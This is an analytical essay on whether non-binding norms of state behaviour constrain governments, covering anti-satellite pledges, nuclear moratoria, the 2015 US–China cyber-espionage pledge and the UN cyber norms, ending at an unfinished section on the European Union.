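# Do Non-Binding Norms of Responsible State Behaviour Constrain Emerging Technologies?

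## What a non-binding norm between states is, and why states choose one

A non-binding norm of responsible state behaviour is a standard that governments accept for their own conduct without making it legally binding. Governments have turned to such norms for several technologies that can do great damage and that develop faster than diplomats can negotiate treaties. They have accepted voluntary rules for cyber operations and guidelines for limiting space debris, and some have declared halts to nuclear tests and to missile tests that destroy satellites. More recently, they have begun writing similar rules for artificial intelligence. Such rules may not change what states do, since a government may accept a rule because it already intended to behave that way, and may drop it once it becomes burdensome.

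Two American commitments about weapons in space show how much legal form can matter. In April 2022 the United States announced that it would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth straight at a satellite. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 37 other countries have made the same commitment. A president could end the American commitment with a single statement. The United States also belongs to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. To leave the treaty, a government must give written notice and wait a year, during which the ban still binds it and other governments have time to object, bargain or prepare.

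### Norms, political commitments and law

Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the standard definition of a norm: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Because the expectation must be collective, no government can create a norm just by announcing it. Finnemore's example is hacking to steal trade secrets for a country's own firms. American complaints did not create a norm against this, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on. A norm also specifies who should do what, so "Information ought to be free" is a principle rather than a norm.

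A political commitment is a promise that a particular government makes to others without making it legally binding. The American pledge of April 2022 began as a political commitment by one state. It becomes a norm to the extent that states come to expect the same restraint of each other.

A treaty is an agreement, normally in writing, that states intend to be legally binding. A state that breaks one commits a wrong under international law and owes a remedy. Customary international law binds states even if they have signed nothing. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Each element needs its own evidence, so even a widespread practice is not enough by itself. The practice does not have to last for any minimum period. A state that objects openly and persistently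 while the rule is forming can remain exempt from it.

"Soft law" is a looser term. Writers use it for resolutions, guidelines, codes and declarations, and sometimes for treaty clauses too vague to enforce. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that scholars still disagreed about the concept after years of use. Some political scientists prefer to grade international rules on three scales: how strongly a rule obliges, how precise it is, and how much power outsiders have to interpret and apply it. These scales are useful because a precise voluntary guideline may guide conduct better than a vague treaty article. But they leave out whether a breach is itself illegal, a yes-or-no question that governments cannot avoid.

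Whether a norm is binding determines how an injured state may respond to a breach. Homburger makes this point about hostile cyber operations in *Conceptual Ambiguity of International Norms on State Behaviour in Cyberspace*. If an operation broke international law, the injured state may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending an obligation it owes the attacker. If the operation broke only a voluntary norm, the injured state may retaliate only in ways that are already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off aid.

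The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is working on how to tell binding agreements from non-binding ones. Its drafting committee's provisional text, presented in Fife (2026), *Non-legally binding international agreements*, bases the distinction on the participants' shared intention. A clause declaring the agreement non-binding is normally enough to show that intention, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, one has to weigh all the evidence, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later behaviour.

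A document's title does little to determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, because they created rights and obligations. In 2018 it found that Chile had no duty to negotiate Bolivia's access to the Pacific, although it called some of the statements at issue politically significant. Mathias Forteau, who reviewed these cases for the International Law Commission in 2025, concluded that a single obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty.

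Drafters therefore choose their verbs with care. The United States told the Commission that it uses "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" only in binding texts. It also asked the Commission to stop using the phrase "non-legally binding international agreements" for the project itself, and eighteen other delegations opposed the word "agreement". They worried that if "agreement" could refer to both binding and non-binding texts, it would no longer help anyone recognise a treaty.

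Suppose the General Assembly adopts a resolution under which states "should" not use malicious code against each other's power grids. States do not sign or ratify a resolution as they would a treaty, and on matters of this kind the United Nations Charter gives the Assembly power only to recommend. Drafters also choose "should" to avoid creating an obligation, even inside treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes how negotiators of the Paris climate agreement wrote "should" instead of "shall" in the clause on emission cuts, which let the Obama administration join without asking Congress.

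It is harder to determine whether the resolution reflects customary law. Under the General Assembly's 2018 conclusions, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can be evidence of custom or contribute to its development. One would have to establish whether states generally leave foreign power grids alone, and whether they do so because they think the law requires it. Delegates' speeches around the vote would be evidence for custom if they described the rule as a restatement of existing duties, and against it if they called the rule voluntary.

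Some "should" sentences restate existing legal duties. An attack that blacked out a country and killed people could violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force whatever the resolution contained. Tsagourias (2019), in *The slow process of normativizing cyberspace*, notes that the 2015 report of a UN expert group on cyber security placed eleven voluntary norms alongside statements about binding law. Breaking the imagined resolution, a non-binding norm, is therefore not illegal in itself, but the same act may break a binding rule.

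### Consequences without legal force

A non-binding text can still have indirect legal effects. Courts may use it to help interpret a treaty, as members of the Commission's drafting committee pointed out. A government may also change its own law to honour it. After the non-binding 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration waived sanctions under powers Congress had already granted, and the waivers had full legal effect at home.

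The political effects can be larger. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, which eased relations between the Western and Soviet blocs, were non-binding. Bradley and colleagues recount that Soviet-bloc dissidents nonetheless organised around them, and that many people think this helped to bring down the Soviet Union. Finnemore argues that states conform even to norms they dislike because they value their standing in a group, much as people wear neckties when the occasion demands it. Norms also "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States", as the 2015 UN experts put it. A government that objects to another's conduct can then point to a standard that the other has accepted.

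### What a norm can limit

States can try to limit a technology's development, testing, possession or use. This distinction matters because people often speak of a norm "on" cyber weapons or anti-satellite weapons when it covers only one of these. A norm may also be prohibitive, meaning that states should refrain from something, or positive, meaning that they should do something.

The UN cyber norms mostly concern use. They ask states to refrain from certain operations and to stop others from launching attacks from their territory, but none forbids a government to build or keep cyber weapons. The 2022 satellite pledge covers only some testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that its wording leaves a government free to fire an anti-satellite missile at a simulated target in empty space. Russia had tested this way, without creating debris, until it destroyed a satellite in November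 2021. The pledge also does not restrict possession. A state can hold much of the capability without fielding a dedicated weapon, as the United States showed in 2008 when it shot down a satellite with a repurposed missile-defence interceptor.

Nuclear restraint covers a wider range of activities. The testing moratorium, a declared halt that each state can end at will, covers explosions but does not limit arsenals. The parallel American and Soviet cuts of 1991 applied to the possession and deployment of nuclear weapons, mainly short-range ones. The space-debris guidelines instead limit a harmful by-product of space activity, whatever the activity's purpose.

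Norms that prohibit developing a technology are hard to find. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion or a cloud of debris far more easily than work in a laboratory, and the same research often serves peaceful ends. Where norms do cover development, they tend to be positive, describing what states should do. The Potomac Officers Club's *New State Department Guidance Covers International Military AI Use* reported from a summit in The Hague on an American declaration on military AI, which sets out good practices for developing and using such systems but does not ask states to forgo them.

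### Why governments prefer the weaker form

In the classic account, *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that states choose informal agreements to avoid a formal, visible pledge and the politics of ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or renounce the bargain. Such agreements can cover major issues, and Lipson cites the one that resolved the Cuban missile crisis.

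The SALT II treaty, a Soviet-American limit on long-range nuclear weapons, shows these advantages. The two leaders signed it in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan had attacked the treaty, yet he pledged in 1982 that the United States "would not undercut" it if the Soviet Union did the same. He did not make clear which parts the pledge covered. In June 1985 he renewed it, but accused Moscow of flight-testing a missile that the treaty prohibited and reserved the right to respond. He abandoned the limits the following year. For about five years the administration had kept some of the benefits of a treaty that it would not defend before the Senate, and it could leave without any formal procedure.

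American presidents have a particularly strong reason to choose non-binding texts, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama about five, according to Bradley and colleagues. Asked in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Non-binding texts also need less paperwork. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told the researchers that review takes an exchange of emails, in which the State Department may suggest changing "shall" to "intend to". Keeping these texts secret has become somewhat harder since September 2023, when a law took effect requiring the executive to report the more significant ones to Congress.

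Other reasons apply to many states. A non-binding rule intrudes less on sovereignty, and states that are unsure how a technology will develop can adjust it as they learn. It can also mask disagreement between states. According to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Russia and China long wanted a binding cyber treaty, chiefly to constrain American capabilities, while the United States believed it was ahead and did not want to limit its freedom of action, so voluntary norms were the remaining option. In such a case, the choice of a non-binding norm is evidence that at least one leading power did not want to be bound, which is probably a reason to expect less of the norm.

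The main objection to informality is that whatever makes a promise easy to give also makes it less believable. Partners learn less from one official's word than from a legislature's open debate and vote, which reveal how much support a commitment has at home. They cannot take a breach to court or count on notice before a state withdraws. Guzman finds it puzzling that states, which already struggle to make credible promises, so often choose designs that reduce credibility further.

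One explanation in this literature is that states choose non-binding norms to limit the harm done by punishing breaches. When a court orders damages, the victim gains what the offender loses. Penalties between states are mostly things like lost reputation and broken cooperation, which hurt the offender without compensating anyone, and often hurt the victim as well. If breaches are likely anyway and a binding agreement would deter few of them, both sides may be better off with a non-binding norm, because the penalties for breaching it are milder.

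The gap in credibility is also smaller than the legal distinction suggests. Treaties also have few enforcers, and in practice a state can always leave one. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which joined the convention against discrimination against women with reservations that critics consider incompatible with the convention's purpose. States do seem more likely to keep binding promises, though part of the difference may come from which promises they choose to make binding. If they choose non-binding norms for the promises they are least sure of keeping, a poor record among those norms would partly reflect that choice, and would not show that the same promises would have fared better as treaties.

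The main non-binding instruments for nuclear weapons, space, cyber operations and military AI are these:

| Year | Instrument | What it asks | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Withdraw and cut short-range nuclear weapons | United States and Soviet Union, then Russia, by parallel statements |
| 1990s | Nuclear testing moratorium | Carry out no nuclear test explosions | The five oldest nuclear powers, each separately; India and Pakistan from 1998 |
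| 2007 | UN space-debris guidelines | Limit debris, including from deliberate destruction | The UN committee on outer space; endorsed by the General Assembly |
| 2015 | UN cyber norms | Refrain from some cyber operations; help to prevent others | A UN expert group by consensus, then the General Assembly |
| 2015 | US–China understanding on commercial espionage | Do not hack to steal trade secrets for national firms | United States and China; then the G20 |
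| 2022 | Anti-satellite test pledge | Conduct no destructive direct-ascent missile tests | United States, then 37 other countries |
| 2023 | Political declaration on military AI | Follow good practices in developing and using military AI | United States, which invited other states to join |

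## Complying with a norm and being constrained by it

A state complies with a norm when its behaviour matches the norm, but the norm constrains the state only if it would otherwise have behaved differently. A country that has never built an anti-satellite missile, for example, can keep the pledge not to test one without changing anything it does. Comparing a state's conduct with the text of a norm is therefore enough to judge compliance but not constraint, which requires an estimate of what the state would have done without the norm.

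A norm can also constrain a state that breaks it. Suppose a government would have run a hundred hacking operations a year against foreign companies, accepts a norm that forbids all of them, and then runs forty. It has broken the norm forty times, but the norm has prevented sixty operations. Even full compliance does not mean that a rule achieves its purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993) recall in *On Compliance* that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

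### Why high compliance may reflect shallow promises

In the early 1990s several scholars reported that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and inferred that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a high rate of compliance cannot support that inference. They reasoned as follows:

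1. States choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend much effort on agreements that they expect members to keep breaking.
2. Most agreements therefore ask for little more than members would have done anyway. The size of the departure from that baseline is the agreement's "depth".
3. A state gains little by cheating on a shallow agreement, so most members will keep it even if nobody punishes breaches.
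4. As agreements get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so members will keep a deep agreement only if they expect heavier punishment.

If this is right, high compliance without enforcement may mean only that states have avoided promises that would need enforcing. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. Both orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

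They illustrate the fourth step with a model of two countries whose tariffs start at 100 percent. Each country will keep an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent if it expects cheating to bring two rounds of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasted forever, the countries could sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the pattern holds wherever each side would like to cheat while the other cooperates.

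Historical evidence suggests that states can comply with agreements that barely constrain them. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood. SALT II, which the United States observed without ratifying, allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. In trade and European integration, where the rules became more demanding over time, governments also strengthened enforcement.

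The main difficulty is measuring depth. Downs and colleagues suggest taking either the situation at signature or the earlier trend as the baseline, and they admit that both are crude. They also have to explain the START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions. They answer that the baseline describes a Soviet system that was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. This is plausible, but a critic who is free to revise the baseline afterwards can make almost any deep agreement look shallow.

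Chayes and Chayes had already set out the opposing view, which became known as the managerial school. They treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption. They think neither this assumption nor the realist claim that states keep promises only when it suits them can be tested in general, because nobody could say how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait. They find their assumption plausible because officials have limited time and do not recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so following rules becomes routine, and anyone who proposes an open breach has to persuade colleagues. When states do fall short, they argue, the cause is often an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, or a change in circumstances.

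Their most important argument is that months of bargaining, among ministries and then with other states, can change what a government believes its interests to be before it signs. If so, the negotiation may have produced the state's wishes at the time of signature, and it is a mistake to treat them as what the state would have wanted anyway. Those who expect norms to matter and those who do not disagree largely over this point, and counting breaches cannot settle it.

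Efforts to control oil pollution from tankers give some support to both schools. Until 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and compliance became almost perfect. A managerial scholar would credit a clearer rule that was easier to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Most non-binding norms between states come with neither inspections nor penalties.

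### The selection problem

The same doubt arises when researchers compare states that join an agreement with states that stay out. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than comparable countries that had not.

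von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what the same countries did before they signed. In the four years before signature, the share that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 percent. The Fund usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so signature often followed the reform. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Those who take it differ from those who do not before anyone swallows a pill, so a comparison of their later health does not isolate what the drug did.

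Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between countries, such as wealth or growth, but they cannot directly measure a government's commitment to open markets, which may lead it both to sign the treaty and to comply afterwards. Von Stein built a statistical model that allows for such hidden causes and concluded that they accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method attributes to the treaty. She estimated that signing made a country 13 points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that.

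In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that governments do not sign at random, but deny that this makes treaties useless. A treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and also hold them to it when circumstances change. Good behaviour before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty, if a government reforms early to be sure it can comply. They also matched between 42 and 47 of 66 signatories with non-signatories that had similar records, including the same number of years with restrictions. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, though the range of uncertainty was wide, from about 4 to 43 points.

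Matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured, which is the problem von Stein raised. But her own method relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes are distributed, and Simmons and Hopkins traced much of the gap between the estimates to other modelling choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time. Even with three decades of data on more than a hundred countries, careful analysts still disagreed over whether the treaty did very little or a good deal.

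The evidence on voluntary norms for new technologies is much thinner, partly because only a few states can test an anti-satellite missile or run a large hacking campaign. When the General Assembly endorses a norm for all its members, as it did with the cyber norms, no states are left outside for comparison. Von Stein also suggests that Article VIII screened countries because joining took real effort, which a non-binding pledge seldom requires.

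### The US–China pledge of September 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge was non-binding and left each side free to spy on the other's armed forces and officials. Because of the word "knowingly", it also did not cover thefts by others that Beijing could say it had not known about. The pledge is a useful test because a private company was already counting Chinese break-ins before the announcement.

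FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that the American security firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The firm counted each successful remote entry into a victim's network as a compromise. It found 262, of which 182 were in American organisations' networks and 80 were in 25 other countries. The data came from breaches its consultants investigated and from its own monitoring services and products. A company that used another supplier, or never noticed the intruders, would probably not appear.

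The count also differs from what the pledge forbids. FireEye included break-ins of every kind, against public bodies as well as companies, and could not always tell theft for commercial gain from military spying. Its chart counts the compromises active in each month. If each compromise were counted only once, the early level of about 60 a month would reach the total of 262 in under five months, so the chart must count long intrusions more than once. The line can therefore fall because intruders leave or defenders evict them, as well as because fewer new attacks begin. It would also lag behind any order from Beijing to stop.

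FireEye did not print the monthly values, so the available figures are other people's readings of its chart. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives a peak of just over 70 in September 2013 and about 10 by the start of September 2015. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, gives estimates made by eye of 35 in December 2014, 15 in August 2015, 10 in September 2015 and 3 in May 2016.

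On these readings the count fell by about 67, from 70 to 3, and about 60 of that drop, or 90 percent, came before the pledge. FireEye concluded that the pledge was one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years.

Chua argues that the pledge nonetheless sped up the decline. From December 2014 to August 2015 the count fell from 35 to 15, or 57 percent. Over the eight months after the pledge it fell from 10 to 3, or 70 percent, and it varied much less from month to month. But with numbers this small, a slight miscount could reverse the comparison. If the true count in May 2016 was 5 instead of 3, the fall after the pledge was only 50 percent. Small counts also tend to vary less than large ones. In absolute terms the decline slowed, as Chua's trend line for the later months is little more than a third as steep as the earlier one.

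A better approach is to ask what the count would have been in May 2016 without the pledge. Extending the earlier figures under four different assumptions gives these rough answers:

| Without the pledge, the monthly count would have... | Expected in May 2016 | Reduction due to the pledge, given an actual count of about 3 |
|---|---|---|
| kept falling at its average rate since the peak of September 2013 | 5 | 2 |
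| kept falling at its faster rate since December 2014 | 3 | none |
| stayed at the level of September 2015 | 10 | 7 |
| gone back up to the level of December 2014 | 35 | 32 |

We cannot determine from the data which row is right. The two upper rows seem the more natural starting point, because the fall had already lasted two years and some of its likely causes were still at work. If either is right, the pledge prevented at most a couple of active compromises a month among the victims FireEye could see. Someone who believes the hacking would have resumed once American pressure eased could reasonably choose one of the lower rows.

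The pledge may also explain part of the earlier fall. According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the agreement. This could be the early compliance that Simmons and Hopkins describe. But FireEye thought China might have held its hackers back to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit, in which case the drop was due to the visit rather than the norm.

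### Rival explanations for the fall

American prosecutions are one possible explanation for the decline. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies, including U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse. These were the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial cyber espionage. FireEye dates the decline from the middle of 2014, immediately after the charges. Publicity alone had not been enough, since the monthly count peaked seven months after FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant exposed the same unit in February 2013.

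The threat of sanctions fits the timing of the summer drop. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them against China. If this threat led Beijing both to restrain its hackers and to make the pledge, the pledge may have added little restraint. Its wording may still have been useful to both sides, because it let Xi give way without admitting to past theft.

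Xi's domestic reforms could explain the fall in hacking without American pressure. From late 2012 Xi campaigned against officers who used state resources for private profit, and he later reorganised the armed forces to bring cyber operations under tighter control. American prosecutors alleged that a Chinese state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence, which is the kind of side business Xi wanted to end. James Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. But the dates fit only loosely, because the campaign began before hacking peaked and the main reorganisation came at the end of 2015, after most of the fall.

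The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Greg Austin, who has written a book on Chinese cyber policy, argued that China was moving from indiscriminate to precisely targeted theft. After a security report exposed one group's main tool in late 2014, FireEye saw the group adopt replacements, some designed to avoid detection. But the directors of the National Security Agency and the CIA, who had their own sources, also reported fewer Chinese attacks. Another group kept exactly the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Concealment probably explains some of the fall, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

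Some of the hackers seem to have gone elsewhere. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the Russian firm Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. One group that had attacked American energy companies turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and former Soviet republics. This could have happened because promises to Washington protected American companies, or because Beijing moved its hackers from commercial theft to military and political spying for its own reasons.

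Goldsmith (2016), a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the pledge, combines several of these explanations in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*. He argues that American exposure of the theft did more to inform Beijing than to frighten it. The penalties that Washington imposed or threatened were not large, but its public accusations showed Xi which units were stealing on the side, and so helped him to discipline them. On this view the two rival governments were cooperating, though neither described it that way.

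This reading raises a problem for the definition of constraint, which treats the state as a single actor with a single plan. If Xi wanted the hacking to stop and some army units did not, the pledge may have constrained the units without constraining Xi. A norm could then change a country's behaviour even if its leader would have chosen the same policy without it, by giving the leader an argument to use against subordinates. Goldsmith leaves open how much commercial theft Xi was willing to tolerate, and there is no public record of what Xi told the units.

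### After the first year

The early signs were encouraging. Britain and the rest of the G20 had accepted the same norm by the end of November 2015. Chua adds that the two governments set up regular talks and a hotline, and that China arrested some hackers at American request. But between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups FireEye tracked still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In one case a group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, so even this was not a clear breach.

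American officials later concluded that China had not kept its 2015 pledge. In March 2018, after an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, the US Trade Representative reported that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, with a hacking campaign that had continued into that year. Senior American officials said the campaign, whose targets included companies that run other firms' computer systems, violated the pledge.

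These accusations should be discounted somewhat because the Trade Representative was building the legal case for tariffs. Even so, they make the most favourable reading of the 2016 figures hard to sustain. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, whereas the men charged in 2018 allegedly worked with a civilian intelligence service. Some of the earlier fall may therefore have occurred because the army withdrew from commercial hacking while other groups carried on. In their 2025 threat assessment, the American intelligence agencies still called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. That judgement also covers military and political spying, which the pledge permits, so it cannot show how much commercial theft continues.

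The pledge probably made a modest difference for a year or two, when Xi had other reasons to want less commercial hacking. There is little sign that it held China back once relations with Washington worsened. It did give American officials a standard that China had publicly accepted, which they used in their accusations against China in 2018.

### Questions to ask when someone says that a norm worked

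- Do the data measure what the norm covers? A count of all break-ins is a poor guide to a promise about one kind of theft.
- What was the trend before the norm? Extend it past the date of adoption, and credit the norm only with the gap between that line and what happened.
- Did the state give up anything that it wanted and was able to do? If not, its compliance is not evidence of constraint.
- What else changed at about the same time, and could it have produced both the promise and the good behaviour?
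- How did comparable states behave that did not accept the norm, or the same state towards countries to which it had promised nothing?
- Would the observer have noticed a breach, and has anyone with different sources confirmed the result?
- Did the restraint last after the state's other reasons for it had gone?

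## The United Nations cyber norms: put into law, but breached by attacks

The pledge Obama and Xi made in September 2015 covered one kind of theft and two governments. Three months earlier, experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, had agreed at the United Nations on a much broader list of eleven norms for how all states should use information and communications technologies. Since then, many governments have passed laws that match parts of the list, especially those on protecting their own networks. Over the same years, hackers whom Western governments identify as Russian officers have blacked out parts of Ukraine, and Chinese hackers have, according to American agencies, prepared to disrupt American utilities. Both trends can continue together because the laws mostly regulate companies at home, while armed forces and intelligence services carry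 out the attacks abroad.

### From an expert report to a permanent forum

*Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) traces the talks back to 1998, when the General Assembly first noted that information technologies could endanger international stability. In 2010 a UN expert group found that states still had no shared understanding of which norms applied to them. The next group agreed in 2013 that existing international law applies to cyberspace. The fourth group, which met from July 2014 to June 2015, wrote the eleven norms. In resolution 70/237, adopted without a vote on 23 December 2015, the General Assembly welcomed the group's report and called on all members to be guided by it.

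A further expert group ended in 2017 without agreement, partly because its members disagreed over whether to spell out how self-defence applies to cyber attacks. The Assembly then ran another small expert group alongside a working group open to every member. Both groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and the expert group added guidance on how to carry out each one.

A second open-ended working group (OEWG) met from 2021 to 2025. No government went on record against the norms, according to Kastelic, but delegations disagreed throughout about what to do next. Most wanted to concentrate on carrying out the existing norms. Russia, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and a few others doubted that voluntary norms were enough and wanted new norms or a binding treaty. The chair drafted a checklist of practical steps for each norm. It had broad support, but Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent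 cybersecurity mechanism* reports that states kept it for further discussion instead of adopting it.

On 11 July 2025 the working group adopted its final report by consensus. According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, the main outcome was an agreement to set up the first permanent UN body on the subject, now called the Global Mechanism. At its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, states confirmed that they would take all decisions by consensus, but then failed to agree on an agenda. According to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, Iran and Russia wanted changes to bring the agenda closer to the agreed mandate.

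The first working session ran from 20 to 24 July. An automatic transcript, the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), shows that delegations adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 on the first morning, after months of consultations by the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. Eight states had objected to outside organisations' applications for admission, and she could not persuade any of them to give way. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, also records that López confirmed that Australia and Egypt will lead an expert group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and that Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead one on helping states to protect it. The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

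These decisions concerned procedure, and none of them added to the norms or dealt with an alleged breach. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements. According to the UN transcript, on the last day Russia objected to an Italian statement about attacks on Ukraine's civilian infrastructure and accused Ukraine of regularly attacking Russia's. Ukraine replied that it was defending itself and that other states had reason to blame and sanction hostile conduct. The chair thanked them and went on to the next item. A body that decides by consensus could hardly have done more, since the accused state would have to agree to any finding against it.

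### Which norms ask for action and which for restraint

*A UN Effect* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026) classifies eight of the norms as positive and three as prohibitive. The last column of this table gives the number of European Union measures that the paper lists under each norm.

| Norm | What states should do, or refrain from doing | Kind | EU measures listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to increase stability and prevent harmful practices | Positive | 6 |
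| b | Consider all relevant information when an incident occurs | Positive | 7 |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts | Prohibitive | 6 |
| d | Cooperate against criminal and terrorist use | Positive | 5 |
| e | Respect human rights and privacy online | Positive | 5 |
| f | Not damage critical infrastructure | Prohibitive | 4 |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Positive | 6 |
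| h | Respond when another state asks for help over attacks on its infrastructure | Positive | 5 |
| i | Keep supply chains secure and curb the spread of malicious tools | Positive | 9 |
| j | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities | Positive | 7 |
| k | Not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks | Prohibitive | 3 |

Some of the norms don't fit neatly into either class. Norm c is worded as a prohibition, but a government follows it mainly by acting, such as by finding and stopping criminals who attack foreign hospitals from its territory. Norm e is worded as a call for action, but following it partly means holding back from surveillance. Only norms f and k are mainly about what a government's own hackers may do to other countries, so they bear most directly on whether the norms constrain states.

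### What the clause on infrastructure leaves out

People who say that an attack on a power grid breaks the UN norms usually mean norm f, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. It asks a state not to carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that "intentionally" damage critical infrastructure or disrupt the public services that infrastructure provides, where those operations are "contrary to its obligations under international law".

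Read literally, the phrase about international law limits the norm to acts that are already illegal. A lawful operation, such as a wartime attack on a power line that supplies an army base, does not breach the norm. The 2015 experts wrote that the norms were not meant to restrict conduct that international law allows. On this reading, norm f singles out one kind of illegal act for political condemnation without creating a new prohibition.

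Few governments have said which cyber operations they consider illegal, and those that have do not all agree. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted only 37 states that had published a position. France considers that an unauthorised intrusion into its systems may violate its sovereignty, while Britain holds that sovereignty does not by itself prohibit cyber operations. A hack that briefly stopped a foreign water plant, without coercing the government or causing serious harm, could therefore be illegal in the French view and legal in the British one. The two governments could then disagree about whether the hack broke a norm they both accept.

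Because the norm uses the word "intentionally", it is also unclear whether it covers a hospital that an attacker never meant to hit, and malicious software often spreads beyond its target. States also have no shared definition of critical infrastructure, and each designates its own. The EU has published a list of sectors that includes energy, health, drinking water and banking. Pawlak and Rupp suggest that this list could help governments judge what is off limits when a foreign state has published no list.

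Espionage falls outside the clause, since spies can copy a power company's plans without damaging or impairing anything. International law does not generally forbid spying, and the major powers all do it. In late 2024 American officials reported that Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected call records and some officials' messages. The intrusion was serious, but on its face it did not breach norm f.

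The clause also barely covers planting access for later use. An intruder who installs a backdoor in a water company's network, ready to shut it down in a future war, has not yet damaged anything. Norm a, under which states should cooperate to prevent practices that may threaten international peace, could apply, but it is too vague to settle a dispute. A ban on planting access would also be hard to check, because the same access can serve for spying or sabotage, and a defender who finds it often cannot tell which the intruder intended.

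### How the European Union carries out the norms

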